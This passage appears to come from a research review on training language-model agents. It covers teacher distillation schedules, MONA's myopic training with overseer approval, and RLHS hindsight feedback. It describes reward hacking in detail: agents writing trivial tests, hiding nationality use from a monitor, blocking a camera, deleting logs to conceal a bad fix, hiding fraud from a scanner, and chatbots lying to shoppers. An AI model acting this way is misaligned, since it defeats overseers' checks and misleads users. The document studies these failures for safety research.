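Much of this gain comes from the takeovers. Training the teacher only to imitate the selected takeovers brought its student to 76.8 per cent on ALFWorld, which accounts for 11 of the 16 points gained. Learning the informed scores added the other five. The repair also helps without a larger teacher. When the 4-billion-parameter model taught itself, it reached 49.9 per cent with plain distillation and 72.7 per cent with distillation after the repair, which is higher than the 9-billion-parameter teacher's score.

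Zhao and Yu say the repair needs no task reward, but this is only partly true of the main ALFWorld result. In their set-up, an ALFWorld episode ends early only if the task is done, and the agreement check considered only takeovers that ended within the turn limit. The check therefore selected successes without using the reward directly. However, a judging model given neither the reward nor the completion message did just as well, at 82.6 per cent, and selecting by the true reward gave 85.9 per cent. The larger practical drawbacks are that the repair needs 19,200 extra episodes and an environment that the researchers can restart from any state.

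### Is the teacher a ceiling?

If the loss reached zero, the student would produce the same outputs as the teacher and perform equally well. In practice, training stops before the student matches the teacher perfectly, and the student can keep strengths that the teacher lacks, so the teacher's performance is not necessarily a ceiling.

Zhao and Yu's other teacher gives clearer evidence for this than the 81.9 per cent result, because the 63.1 per cent was the original teacher's score and the repaired teacher might also do better at the tasks. The other teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, completed only 2.9 per cent of WebShop tasks, mostly because it kept answering without using the shopping tool. A 4-billion-parameter student trained on its unrepaired scores still improved from 15.5 to 24.7 per cent. The student's text already contained proper tool calls, so the teacher could score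 sensible shopping that it rarely started by itself. An 8-billion-parameter student got slightly worse with the same teacher, falling from 23.6 to 20.3 per cent.

Training on a teacher's scores therefore makes the student behave more like the teacher, without strictly limiting how good the student can become. This helps while the student is worse than the teacher in the ways that matter, but it may hold the student back once it has caught up.

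### When the teacher's preferences stop helping

He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, directly measured whether a step written by the teacher raises the student's chance of reaching a correct answer. They stopped a student's solution before a reasoning step and continued it with a new step from the student, the student's original step, or a step from the teacher. The student always wrote the rest, and they estimated the chance of a correct answer from 128 continuations of each kind. A step's expected reasoning-step return is how much it changes that chance compared with having the student generate a new step.

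They did this for 30,000 steps in mathematics, with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher.

| | Student's original step | Teacher's step instead |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ended right | +0.032 | +0.007 |
| Attempts that ended wrong | −0.021 | +0.064 |

The pattern in the middle column was inevitable, since steps from successful attempts are on average better than a fresh choice and steps from failed attempts are worse. The last column is more informative, because it shows that a step from the teacher raised the chance of success by about six percentage points on failed attempts and by less than one on successful ones.

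Distillation scores the student's own steps instead of inserting the teacher's, and these scores were a poor guide to the steps' value. On failed attempts, the gap between the two models' probabilities correlated at +0.11 with the value of the student's step. On successful attempts the correlation was −0.09, so the steps the teacher favoured were, if anything, slightly worse.

*RetireOPD* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a disagreement. In one successful ALFWorld episode, the student had to put a cooled tomato in the microwave, and the teacher gave its correct move towards the microwave a strongly negative score. We can't tell from one chosen episode how common this is, but the training results suggest that the conflict matters.

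Their teacher is the same size as the student but receives written advice about the task that the student doesn't. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model given the advice completed only 23.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, so the researchers first used outcome rewards to train the teacher to use the advice. They then trained the student on both outcome rewards and the teacher's scores. They permanently removed the teacher from training once the gap between the two models had stopped shrinking and the student had reached 90 per cent of the teacher's success rate.

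The reason for watching the gap is a short calculation. Let $g$ be the direction that raises expected reward fastest and $h$ the direction that widens the gap $D$ fastest. With weight $\lambda$ on the teacher, training moves the student along $g - \lambda h$, so the gap changes at the rate

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \langle g, h\rangle - \lambda\lVert h\rVert^2$$

If the gap has stopped shrinking, $\langle g,h\rangle$ must be at least $\lambda\lVert h\rVert^2$. Either $h$ is close to zero and the student has little left to learn from the teacher, or optimizing the reward moves the student away from the teacher. In the second case, dropping the teacher speeds up the gain in reward by $\lambda\langle g,h\rangle$. In practice, training provides only a noisy estimate of the gap, and Song and Zheng point out that this estimate doesn't directly measure the conflict between the reward and the teacher.

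On ALFWorld, a 3-billion-parameter student reached a success rate of 75.0 per cent when trained on outcome rewards alone and 74.2 per cent when trained on the teacher's scores alone. Using both throughout gave 82.8 per cent. Dropping the teacher's scores after 60 of the 150 training steps gave 93.8 per cent, well above the teacher's own 79.7, and bringing them back at step 90 didn't help. Dropping them at six other points between steps 50 and 100 gave 89.0 to 91.4 per cent. The difference between 89.0 and 93.8 is six of the 128 validation tasks, so exactly when the scores are dropped seems to matter less than dropping them at all.

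GiGPO, which computes step credit from final outcomes without a teacher, still reached 92.2 per cent in the same comparison. RetireOPD's lead was larger on WebShop, where it scored 77.3 per cent against GiGPO's 69.5 per cent.

### Why early help turns into a late obstacle

*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains the change as a trade-off between noise and bias. Early on, the student rarely succeeds, so outcome rewards provide little or no information and even a biased teacher helps. Once the student succeeds often, outcome rewards are informative, but the teacher is still biased.

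Their simplest model treats the reward loss and the teacher loss as two bowls of the same shape whose lowest points are a distance $b$ apart. Training on the reward plus $\lambda$ times the teacher loss settles at

$$\theta_\lambda = \theta^* + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,b$$

where $\theta^*$ is best for reward. With equal weights the student ends up halfway between the two, and more training won't bring it closer to $\theta^*$. Only a falling $\lambda$ does that.

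In their method, the student's own results determine how much weight the teacher's scores get. The teacher is a running average of the student that also sees the correct solution, and training uses its scores only on questions where all 16 sampled answers are wrong, from which GRPO would learn nothing. If each answer is right with probability $p$, all 16 are wrong with probability $(1-p)^{16}$, which is 18.5 per cent at $p = 0.1$, 2.8 per cent at 0.2 and 0.3 per cent at 0.3. The teacher's scores are therefore used less often on each question as the student improves on it, without a preset schedule.

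On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 per cent with GRPO, 65.7 with the teacher's scores alone and 70.3 with this rule. The methods that used a teacher also improved faster at first. The rule's final lead over the teacher's scores alone is somewhat uncertain, because its average varied between 66.6 and 70.3 per cent, with no consistent trend, when the researchers changed how many of the teacher's candidate tokens entered the loss.

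Ardywibowo and colleagues measured the bias by comparing each method's updates with a careful estimate of the direction that would raise the student's reward. GRPO's error was mostly noise. When the teacher was just the student with extra information, the updates had little noise, but their bias grew as training went on. Accuracy on competition mathematics followed the same pattern, improving quickly before levelling off and finishing at 61.2 per cent, compared with 68.4 per cent for GRPO. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the self-taught model succeeded on 2.8 per cent of single attempts, down from 5.2 per cent before training.

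Their solution is to keep improving the teacher by training it on outcome rewards, with a penalty for diverging from the student. This brings the teacher closer to the ideal one in their formula. The method gave 72.1 per cent in mathematics with no outcome reward on the student's own answers. It wasn't enough for agents: on AppWorld, where the agent operates simulated apps, the student reached 51.9 per cent against GRPO's 62.2. It needed outcome rewards of its own to reach 72.1 per cent there.

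### Teacher first, outcome reward later

These methods follow much the same schedule, relying less on the teacher as training proceeds. RetireOPD sets this schedule explicitly, while in *I-SDPO* it results from the student's rising success rate. He and Li use rewards on successful attempts and the teacher on failed ones, so the teacher's share shrinks as failures become rarer. During their training, the benefit of a teacher's step on failed attempts also fell, from 0.137 to 0.052. HuRL gradually removes an overseer's ratings based on the same reasoning.

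Among the studies that Song and Zheng review, one found that distillation followed by outcome training beat doing both at once on logic tasks, but in mathematics its lead was smaller or the two methods tied. Another found that distillation hardly improved accuracy at first but led to larger gains once outcome training began, so testing the student right after distillation would have understated the teacher's benefit. That comparison didn't account for the resources used in distillation. In a third study, however, the smallest coding model did better with distillation alone than with outcome rewards and a teacher signal that was gradually reduced.

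The studies also disagree on what to do with a wrong answer when another answer to the same question is right. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that sending the wrong answer to the teacher did worse than leaving the whole group to GRPO, because GRPO learns from the contrast between right and wrong answers. The method of He and Li does send it to the teacher, and averaged 59.4 per cent over eight benchmarks, compared with 54.0 for plain distillation and 50.5 for GRPO. The results may differ because He and Li's teacher was a larger and much more accurate model, while Zhang, Ma and colleagues used the student itself, shown the solution, as the teacher.

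Switching from the teacher's scores to the outcome reward also depends on that reward being sound. In these experiments a program can check the answer or the state of a simulated room, so dropping the teacher late in training loses little fidelity. With a test script that accepts wrong repairs, the same schedule would remove the teacher just as the student became skilled enough to find the script's gaps. The student's success rate would keep rising, and none of the signals used in these methods would distinguish that from real improvement.

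## Short-sighted training on an overseer's far-sighted approval

An overseer who doesn't trust the outcome measure can limit the agent to plans the overseer understands, and accept that it will score worse on that measure. The overseer then rates each action by how useful they expect it to be, and training ignores what happens afterwards. TAMER's designers trained agents this way because it made learning easier. AI safety researchers later argued for it because a far-sighted agent may find plans that score well for reasons its overseer would reject.

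### From approved actions to supervised processes

Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after long reflection, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An agent with a goal instead picks the action it expects to lead to the best result, even if no one else can see why. In chess, the approval-directed agent plays the moves its overseer thinks are good. It acts only on what looks good to both itself and the overseer, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of its decisions.

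In exchange, the overseer can expect milder failures. An overseer who rates actions carelessly gets an agent that acts carelessly, which is easier to notice and correct than the result of specifying a goal slightly wrongly. In that case, the agent may pursue the wrong goal with all its ability and have a reason to hide the mistake. The overseer also only has to judge which of today's actions seem sensible, rather than define a good future in advance.

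The ratings still have to reflect how much better or worse one action is than another. Suppose a software agent is 99 per cent sure that a folder holds only temporary files, and believes that the overseer knows whether it does. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, deleting the folder has an expected rating of 0.99, compared with 0.01 for backing it up first, so the agent deletes it. If the overseer instead gives 1 for a harmless deletion, −100 for destroying real work, and 0.9 for a backup in either case, deletion has an expected rating of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. This is lower than the 0.9 for a backup, so the agent makes the backup.

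Ought, the organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit, made a broader case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). It describes a spectrum of systems. At one end, developers train the whole system on its final results. At the other, they divide the task into steps that people understand and supervise the reasoning in each. In Ought's example, an outcome-based business adviser learns from company returns which decisions look good in hindsight, while a process-based one imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who evaluates them with the help of AI tools.

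Ought gives two arguments for judging a system's process rather than its outcomes. The first is that for long-range forecasts, policy decisions and much theoretical research, outcomes arrive too late or not at all, so judging the process is the only way to give feedback. People already rely on such judgments. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had watched similar telescopes do it. The second argument is that a capable enough system will eventually game any outcome measure if corrupting the measure is easier than doing the task.

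Ought was less confident that developers would choose process-based systems. Training end to end can almost always improve a given metric, and computer vision and language processing had both moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones. Once developers tune every part for a global score, the parts lose the separate meanings that made it possible to supervise them.

### What MONA rewards

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, turned the idea into a training method and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. For each action, training maximises

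$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

and nothing else. The first term is the immediate reward from the environment. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task.

The approval can come from a person, a written rule, an AI model or a research project that takes weeks, but it must not depend on seeing what the action led to. The agent may explain why its action is a good idea, although this gives it more opportunity to mislead the overseer within a single step. MONA doesn't limit how much the agent thinks before it acts, whereas Ought wanted to limit opaque computation inside each step.

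MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacks, in which at least two steps are each necessary for the high reward but not sufficient alone. The debugging agent carried out such a hack when it removed log messages and then submitted a flawed repair. Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the incentive for these hacks, using a diagram with an arrow from each action to everything it affects. An agent has an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to a reward that training counts for that action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later state and reward lies on such a path, while under MONA only the present state and the two present rewards do.

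Under MONA, an agent still gains by making its current step look better than it is. The overseer therefore still has to detect single-step hacks, which Farquhar and colleagues argue are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones. The method depends on choosing steps small enough that the overseer can judge each one and the agent can't do unacceptable damage in a single step.

### Writing tests, then code

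Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same step rewards for both. The methods differed only in their horizon, so a better-informed overseer can't explain the difference in results.

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash turned a written programming problem into code in two turns. On the first turn it wrote ten tests, and a fixed copy of the model, acting as overseer, scored them from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness. By design, this score did not reflect how well the tests covered the problem. On the second turn the model wrote the code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. To measure real performance, the researchers used a separate set of ten to twenty good tests for each problem. They trained on 649 problems, evaluated on another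 500, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

The test-writing score had a tenth of the weight of the code score. Suppose one agent writes varied tests and its code passes eight of them, while another writes the same easy test ten times and its code passes all ten. If every test is correct and we ignore the length penalty, training credits the first turn as follows.

| Credit for writing the tests | Varied tests | One easy test repeated |
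|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 |
| MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The overseer gives both sets of tests the same score, but ordinary training still favours the easy set because it makes the next turn's reward easier to earn.

Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a higher measured reward than MONA but did worse on the separate tests. After about 500 updates, when asked to sort a list of numbers, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. That call takes eight more characters, which adds a length penalty of 0.016 points, so the correct solution would have scored slightly lower on the ordinary agent's weak tests.

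MONA gave the agent no incentive to write varied tests either. The variety presumably came from habits the model already had, so the experiment is better evidence that a short horizon preserves good habits than that an overseer's approval can teach them. The researchers also had to prompt the model to act as a bad programmer, because it could already solve most of the problems. Without that prompt, ordinary training still taught the hack, but the MONA agent learned nothing new.

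On the second turn, the agent could still carry out a single-step hack by writing code that recognised each of its own tests and returned the expected answer. MONA does not prevent this, although the length penalty would discourage it.

### Loan decisions

In the second environment, the same model judged invented applications for a $5,000 loan and was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. On the first turn, the model rewrote the application without nationality, and a separate monitoring model deducted up to 1 point for any mention or hint of it. On the second turn, the model saw only its rewrite and accepted or rejected the application. It gained 1 point if its decision matched the label in the data and lost 1 otherwise.

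By design, nationality predicted the label perfectly in the data, while cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) predicted it 70 per cent of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision. Any higher average means the agent is using nationality.

Across five seeds, ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit, while MONA approached but did not pass it. The monitor deducted less than 0.002 points from either. To test for reliance on nationality, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the label. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The ordinary agent's decisions therefore depended on nationality. A developer looking only at the monitor would have seen no difference between the two agents.

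The monitor's score seems to have had little effect on either agent. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the results were much the same. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. The two agents differed because ordinary training also credited the rewrite with the reward for the decision.

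The researchers also checked whether the hack really took two steps. They gave the agent's rewrites to an untrained copy of the model and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early in ordinary training, the copy did almost as well as the agent, so the hack depended mostly on the rewrite. Later the agent clearly outperformed the copy, which suggests that its two turns had adapted to each other.

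Multi-step hacks don't always emerge, even when they would increase reward. In another environment, which Farquhar and colleagues describe only in an appendix, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They could have earned more by taking turns to win at a very low price. Under ordinary training, the agents tried such arrangements but went back to competing, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. Agents trained with MONA also competed. The researchers attribute the lack of lasting collusion to the training set-up, which was more complicated than in the other environments.

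### A camera and two boxes

Two turns are too few to show what happens at intermediate horizons, so the third environment is a small grid world in which tasks take up to 50 moves. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole in the corner. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can then get both boxes into the hole. An honest run of 8 moves would earn 0.92 points, while a hack that took 20 moves would earn 1.80.

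The researchers calculated approval from how well a properly behaved agent would do from each state, then added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. With exact approval and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera from more starting positions.

Noise made agents with short horizons fail at the task more often, so agents needed a longer horizon to do it well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for good performance but too short for the hack. The range of such horizons was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more moves. In a real task, nobody knows how many steps the shortest undetected hack takes, so a designer would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

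Agents that received no approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but they hacked less than agents that received very noisy approval from an overseer with poor foresight.

MONA can also remove a hack that an agent already uses, at least in a small network whose overseer is exactly right. To test whether MONA agents avoid the hack only because they never discover it, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. It switched to the intended behaviour after about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn it.

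### When approval depends on outcomes

Forecasting how useful an action will be is hard. An overseer could instead let a model continue from the action and use the reward it gets as the approval. Math-Shepherd labels reasoning steps this way. Farquhar and colleagues tried it on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model read each rewrite and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the rewrite.

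The hack returned even though the agent still had a horizon of one step, and changing the applicant's nationality again changed its decisions. The agent could no longer gain by cooperating with its later self, but it could gain by writing whatever led the frozen copy to make the high-scoring decision. The short horizon didn't prevent this because the approval that rewarded the first turn now depended on the second turn's result. In terms of the incentive theorem, this restored a path from the rewrite through the decision to a reward that training counted.

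Farquhar and colleagues rank kinds of approval by how much they depend on what the agent achieves. In the strictest kind, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer took over. They expect it will often be better to ask whether the action would help if the agent carried on, as in their language-model experiments. An overseer could also delegate the prediction to experts or a prediction market, but traders who profit from accurate forecasts might recognise that a rewrite would lead to a high score and have no reason to report that it did so improperly. In the least strict kind, the overseer watches the whole run and scores each step by the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

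Excluding outcomes makes some of the overseer's mistakes permanent. In the household-chores game, the judging model rated putting away an unheated mug above opening the microwave until it was shown the rest of the run. Under MONA, it would not have been shown the rest, and no outcome reward would have counteracted its mistake.

### Replacing the exact overseer with a learned one

The grid-world overseer knew how well a properly behaved agent would do from every state, which no real overseer does. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced that overseer with two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to a run with the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to a hacked run. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

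| | Runs with the hack | Runs with the intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA, exact overseer | 0% | 99.9% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows are reference figures from data the original researchers released, and only the third comes from a new run. That run was about 650 times shorter than the others, so the table can't show how much learned approval reduces performance. With so little training, even the exact overseer might have produced a poor agent. The 0 per cent in the last row is just as hard to interpret, because an agent that seldom completes the task has few chances to hack it. Heath makes both points and adds that most of the new results come from a single random seed.

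A fair test would train agents with the exact and the learned overseer for the same number of steps, and long enough for either agent to succeed or start hacking. The learned overseer should also not be trained on examples of the hack, as one of Heath's classifiers was, because MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody has recognised yet.

### The cost in performance

Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning AlphaGo's Move 37, but they reply that most tasks lack Go's exact measure of success. When the measure is flawed, a strategy that baffles experts but scores well might be a discovery or might exploit the flaw, and the overseer can't assume that anyone will be able to tell which.

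Whether to give up such strategies depends on how often they are harmful and how much harm they do. Suppose nine in ten are discoveries worth 1 each and the tenth does damage of 20. The average strategy is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so an overseer who can't tell them apart should give up all of them. If the damage were only 5, the average would be +0.4 and the overseer should accept the risk.

An agent trained with MONA can do more than its overseer could alone. People can often recognise a good plan that they wouldn't have thought of, and an agent can carry out an understandable plan faster and more consistently than a person could. Like AggreVaTe, MONA can match or beat an expert if the expert's estimates are accurate. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent learns an optimal policy, despite its short horizon, if the approval reflects the best possible policy.

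Critics have argued that for long projects no overseer could supply enough foresight. By turn 22, the debugging agent may have read forty files, come to suspect the timing of two processes, and proposed a small change to one function. Confirming that the change looks reasonable isn't enough, because hundreds of others do too. Training will teach the agent to prefer the useful change only if the reviewer scores it higher than the rest, and a reviewer who hasn't followed the investigation can't do that without repeating much of it. Under ordinary training, the tests would eventually show which change worked.

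Gathering information raises the same difficulty. The value of an odd experiment depends on what the agent already suspects and what it would do with each possible result. A reviewer who doesn't share those suspicions will tend to underrate the experiment.

Some measures partly address this problem. The reviewer can read the agent's history and explanation, and get help from other AI models. Training can use larger steps, so that the reviewer judges a whole experiment rather than each command. It can also count environmental rewards over a few steps before relying on approval, as in some of the grid-world runs. One misjudged approval needn't ruin the project, since the agent can recover on the next turn if the reviewer has noticed the mistake by then.

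These answers all have drawbacks. Longer explanations and larger steps give the agent more opportunity to mislead the reviewer, and a longer horizon allows longer hacks. The language-model experiments are inconclusive because they lasted two turns and the model was already good at both. In the agent studies where judged steps raised success rates, training also used the final outcome. Most methods without a trainer eventually overtook TAMER's Tetris agents, which gives the critics some support.

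### Far-sighted goals after short-sighted training

The incentive theorem describes what training rewards, but a trained agent may care about something else. In a 2020 essay cited by Farquhar and colleagues, Richard Ngo argued against relying on myopic training for safety. To predict what a competent overseer will approve, an agent has to understand what actions lead to. It may come to want some of those results for their own sake. As long as pursuing them also earns approval, training strengthens the desire, and nothing in the next step's score reveals it. The agent could then act on that desire even when the overseer would disapprove.

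Ngo's argument also has a mathematical side. Any approval scores $M(s,a)$ can be converted into rewards for a far-sighted agent:

$$R(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} M(s',a')\right]$$

An agent that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards will choose the action with the highest approval in every state, just as the myopic agent does. For example, the overseer who underrated X gives an approval of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for moving to X, 0.81 for moving to Y, and 1 for the step from X to the goal. The converted reward for moving to X is 0.63 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.27, and the next step earns 1, so the short route is worth −0.27 + 0.9 = 0.63. The long route is still worth 0.81. The overseer's error doesn't cancel this time, so the far-sighted agent also takes the long route.

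A far-sighted agent can thus also be made to follow its overseer's opinions, but using a short horizon is much easier in practice. To give converted rewards, the overseer would have to work out at each step how highly the best next action would score, and the agent would then have to redo credit assignment that the overseer had already done. Mistakes would also matter more. A myopic agent whose overseer rates one harmless action 0.05 too high may take that action when it should have done something else. But if a converted reward is 0.05 too high and the step is part of a loop, a far-sighted agent can collect the error each time it repeats the loop, as the robot frog did with its trainers' praise.

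This reply works best when the overseer's errors are small and unrelated. If the overseer is wrong about where a whole plan leads, it may approve every step, and a myopic agent will carry out the plan as readily as a far-sighted one. The overseer might make this mistake without the agent intending it, or because the agent has learned to describe its plans persuasively.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA removes one incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't do it. A model with a settled character from earlier training might pursue hacks that reinforcement learning never rewarded. Their test with the camera-blocking agent is mildly encouraging, because MONA removed an existing multi-step habit. But the agent hacked in every training run, so the approval could correct it each time. If a goal affected the agent's behavior only in unusual situations, the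 overseer would have nothing to correct.

### When the trade is worth making

Despite their results, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking in those systems and fix it before it did serious harm, so giving up performance wasn't worthwhile. Chatbot training that scores each reply separately already used part of MONA.

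Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Suppose an agent that earns money online finds a way to commit fraud, and a program that scans its messages detects it. If the developer makes the scan part of the reward and trains over the whole task, the agent can learn either to stop the fraud or to hide it from the scan, since both earn the reward. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. Under MONA, disguising the message earns no extra reward unless the overseer thinks the disguised version is a better step.

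The advice to wait depended on how well developers could detect hacking at the time. It is weaker for later systems whose hacks they can't reliably find. Developers may not know when they have reached that point, because a monitor stops flagging hacks both when training has removed them and when the system has learned to evade the monitor.

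## When the agent's output influences the overseer's judgment of it

A short horizon doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking, in which the agent makes its current step look better than it is. Suppose the debugging agent claims to have checked every file that calls the function it changed. A reviewer who believes this will expect the repair to work and will score the step highly, even if the agent checked nothing.

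Here the agent's own words cause the overseer's mistake, whereas the overseer who distrusted the route through X was wrong before the agent did anything. Training can make the mistake larger because it makes claims that raise the score more common. Sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, is an example. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't solve it.

### Rating advice before and after the outcome

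Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem in chatbots that give advice. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a conversation when it ends. Someone who has just received shopping advice hasn't used the product yet, so the rating is foresight feedback, based on how well they expect the purchase to turn out. The chatbot has just influenced that expectation. Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) shows the evaluator a simulation of what happens after the conversation before asking for a rating.

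The main test was a simulated shop with ten kinds of product. In each conversation, the user had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose among three items or buy nothing. Each item had a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the user had to ask about them. The researchers scored the user's decision as follows:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the user buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the item fails the requirement} \\ c_{\min}/c & \text{if the item meets the requirement} \end{cases}$$

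Here $c$ is the price the user paid and $c_{\min}$ is the price of the cheapest suitable item. Someone who pays $1,250 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 gets 0.8.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user and chose the better of two conversations, either as soon as they ended or after a simulated outcome. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train on each kind of advice. They trained some chatbots with PPO, in which the chatbot generates new answers and a reward model scores them, and others with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the chatbot directly on the recorded comparisons. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

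| Training method | When the evaluator gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | At the end of the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| DPO | At the end of the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | +0.18 |

Only failed purchases score below zero, and none scores below −1. An average of −0.71 therefore means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated users bought something that didn't meet their requirement, yet gave nearly the highest possible ratings. PPO did significantly more harm than DPO under immediate feedback, perhaps because a method that keeps generating new answers has more chances to find persuasive ones.

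With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. With hindsight feedback, both rose, but satisfaction ended much lower than with immediate feedback, probably in part because honest advice sometimes disappoints people. In one conversation, none of the three items had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said that none did.

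The pattern was similar when Llama-3-8B recommended restaurants and online courses. Training only on the shop task also affected honesty on other tasks. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

### What happened with human shoppers

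Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to try two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, in ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about features and prices, received answers the models had written in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

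| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings hardly differ, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings also had no significant correlation with true utility.

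This study shows that the trained chatbot misleads real people. Because the training feedback came from a simulated judge, the study doesn't show that real people's ratings would have trained the chatbot to do so. In the second rating, participants who bought nothing had received no new information, so they couldn't mark down a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase, though the utility score does count that loss.

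### Why the simulated outcome must not depend on the conversation

Hindsight helps only if the chatbot's claims can't change the outcome that the evaluator sees. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution. The user buys nothing if the chatbot admits this, but buys television A if the chatbot claims that A has 8K. The table gives illustrative ratings.

| When the evaluator rates the advice | Honest answer | False claim |
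|---|---|---|
| At the end of the conversation | 0 | +1 |
| After an outcome based on A's real features | 0 | −1 |
| After an outcome based on the conversation | 0 | +1 |

In the last row, the simulator's prompt includes the false claim, and its output describes the user enjoying an 8K picture. This gives the evaluator a second account based on the same false belief, so training rewards the lie again. Liang and colleagues point out that a designer can prevent this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The chatbot still affects the outcome by influencing what the user buys, as a shopping adviser should, but it can't affect the simulator's information about the product.

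The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. If it wrongly gives A an 8K screen 20 per cent of the time, regardless of what the chatbot said, the false claim earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than the honest answer. Lying would earn more than honesty only if the simulator were wrong more than half the time. When the researchers used the chatbot's own, weaker model as the simulator, PPO training still produced a positive utility of 0.12.

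Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones. If the simulator always wrongly describes expensive televisions as having 8K resolution, the chatbot can earn high ratings by recommending expensive televisions. Keeping the conversation out of the prompt prevents the chatbot from causing such errors, but the chatbot can still learn to steer users towards products that the simulator gets wrong.

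The simulation also has to run long enough for the consequences to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees $N$ steps of the future, the measured difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible on one step. If these differ by 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A simulation that ends when the user unpacks the television can reveal a missing feature, but not a screen that fails in its second year.

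### The case for hiding the outcome

RLHS shows the overseer what a step led to, but MONA requires the overseer to judge the step without that information, because an agent can influence outcomes as well as opinions. When the debugging agent deleted the incriminating log messages, the reviewer found this odd. A reviewer who first saw the finished run would find passing tests and no error messages, and might decide that the deletion had been sensible tidying. Feedback given in hindsight would then reward the agent for hiding the evidence.

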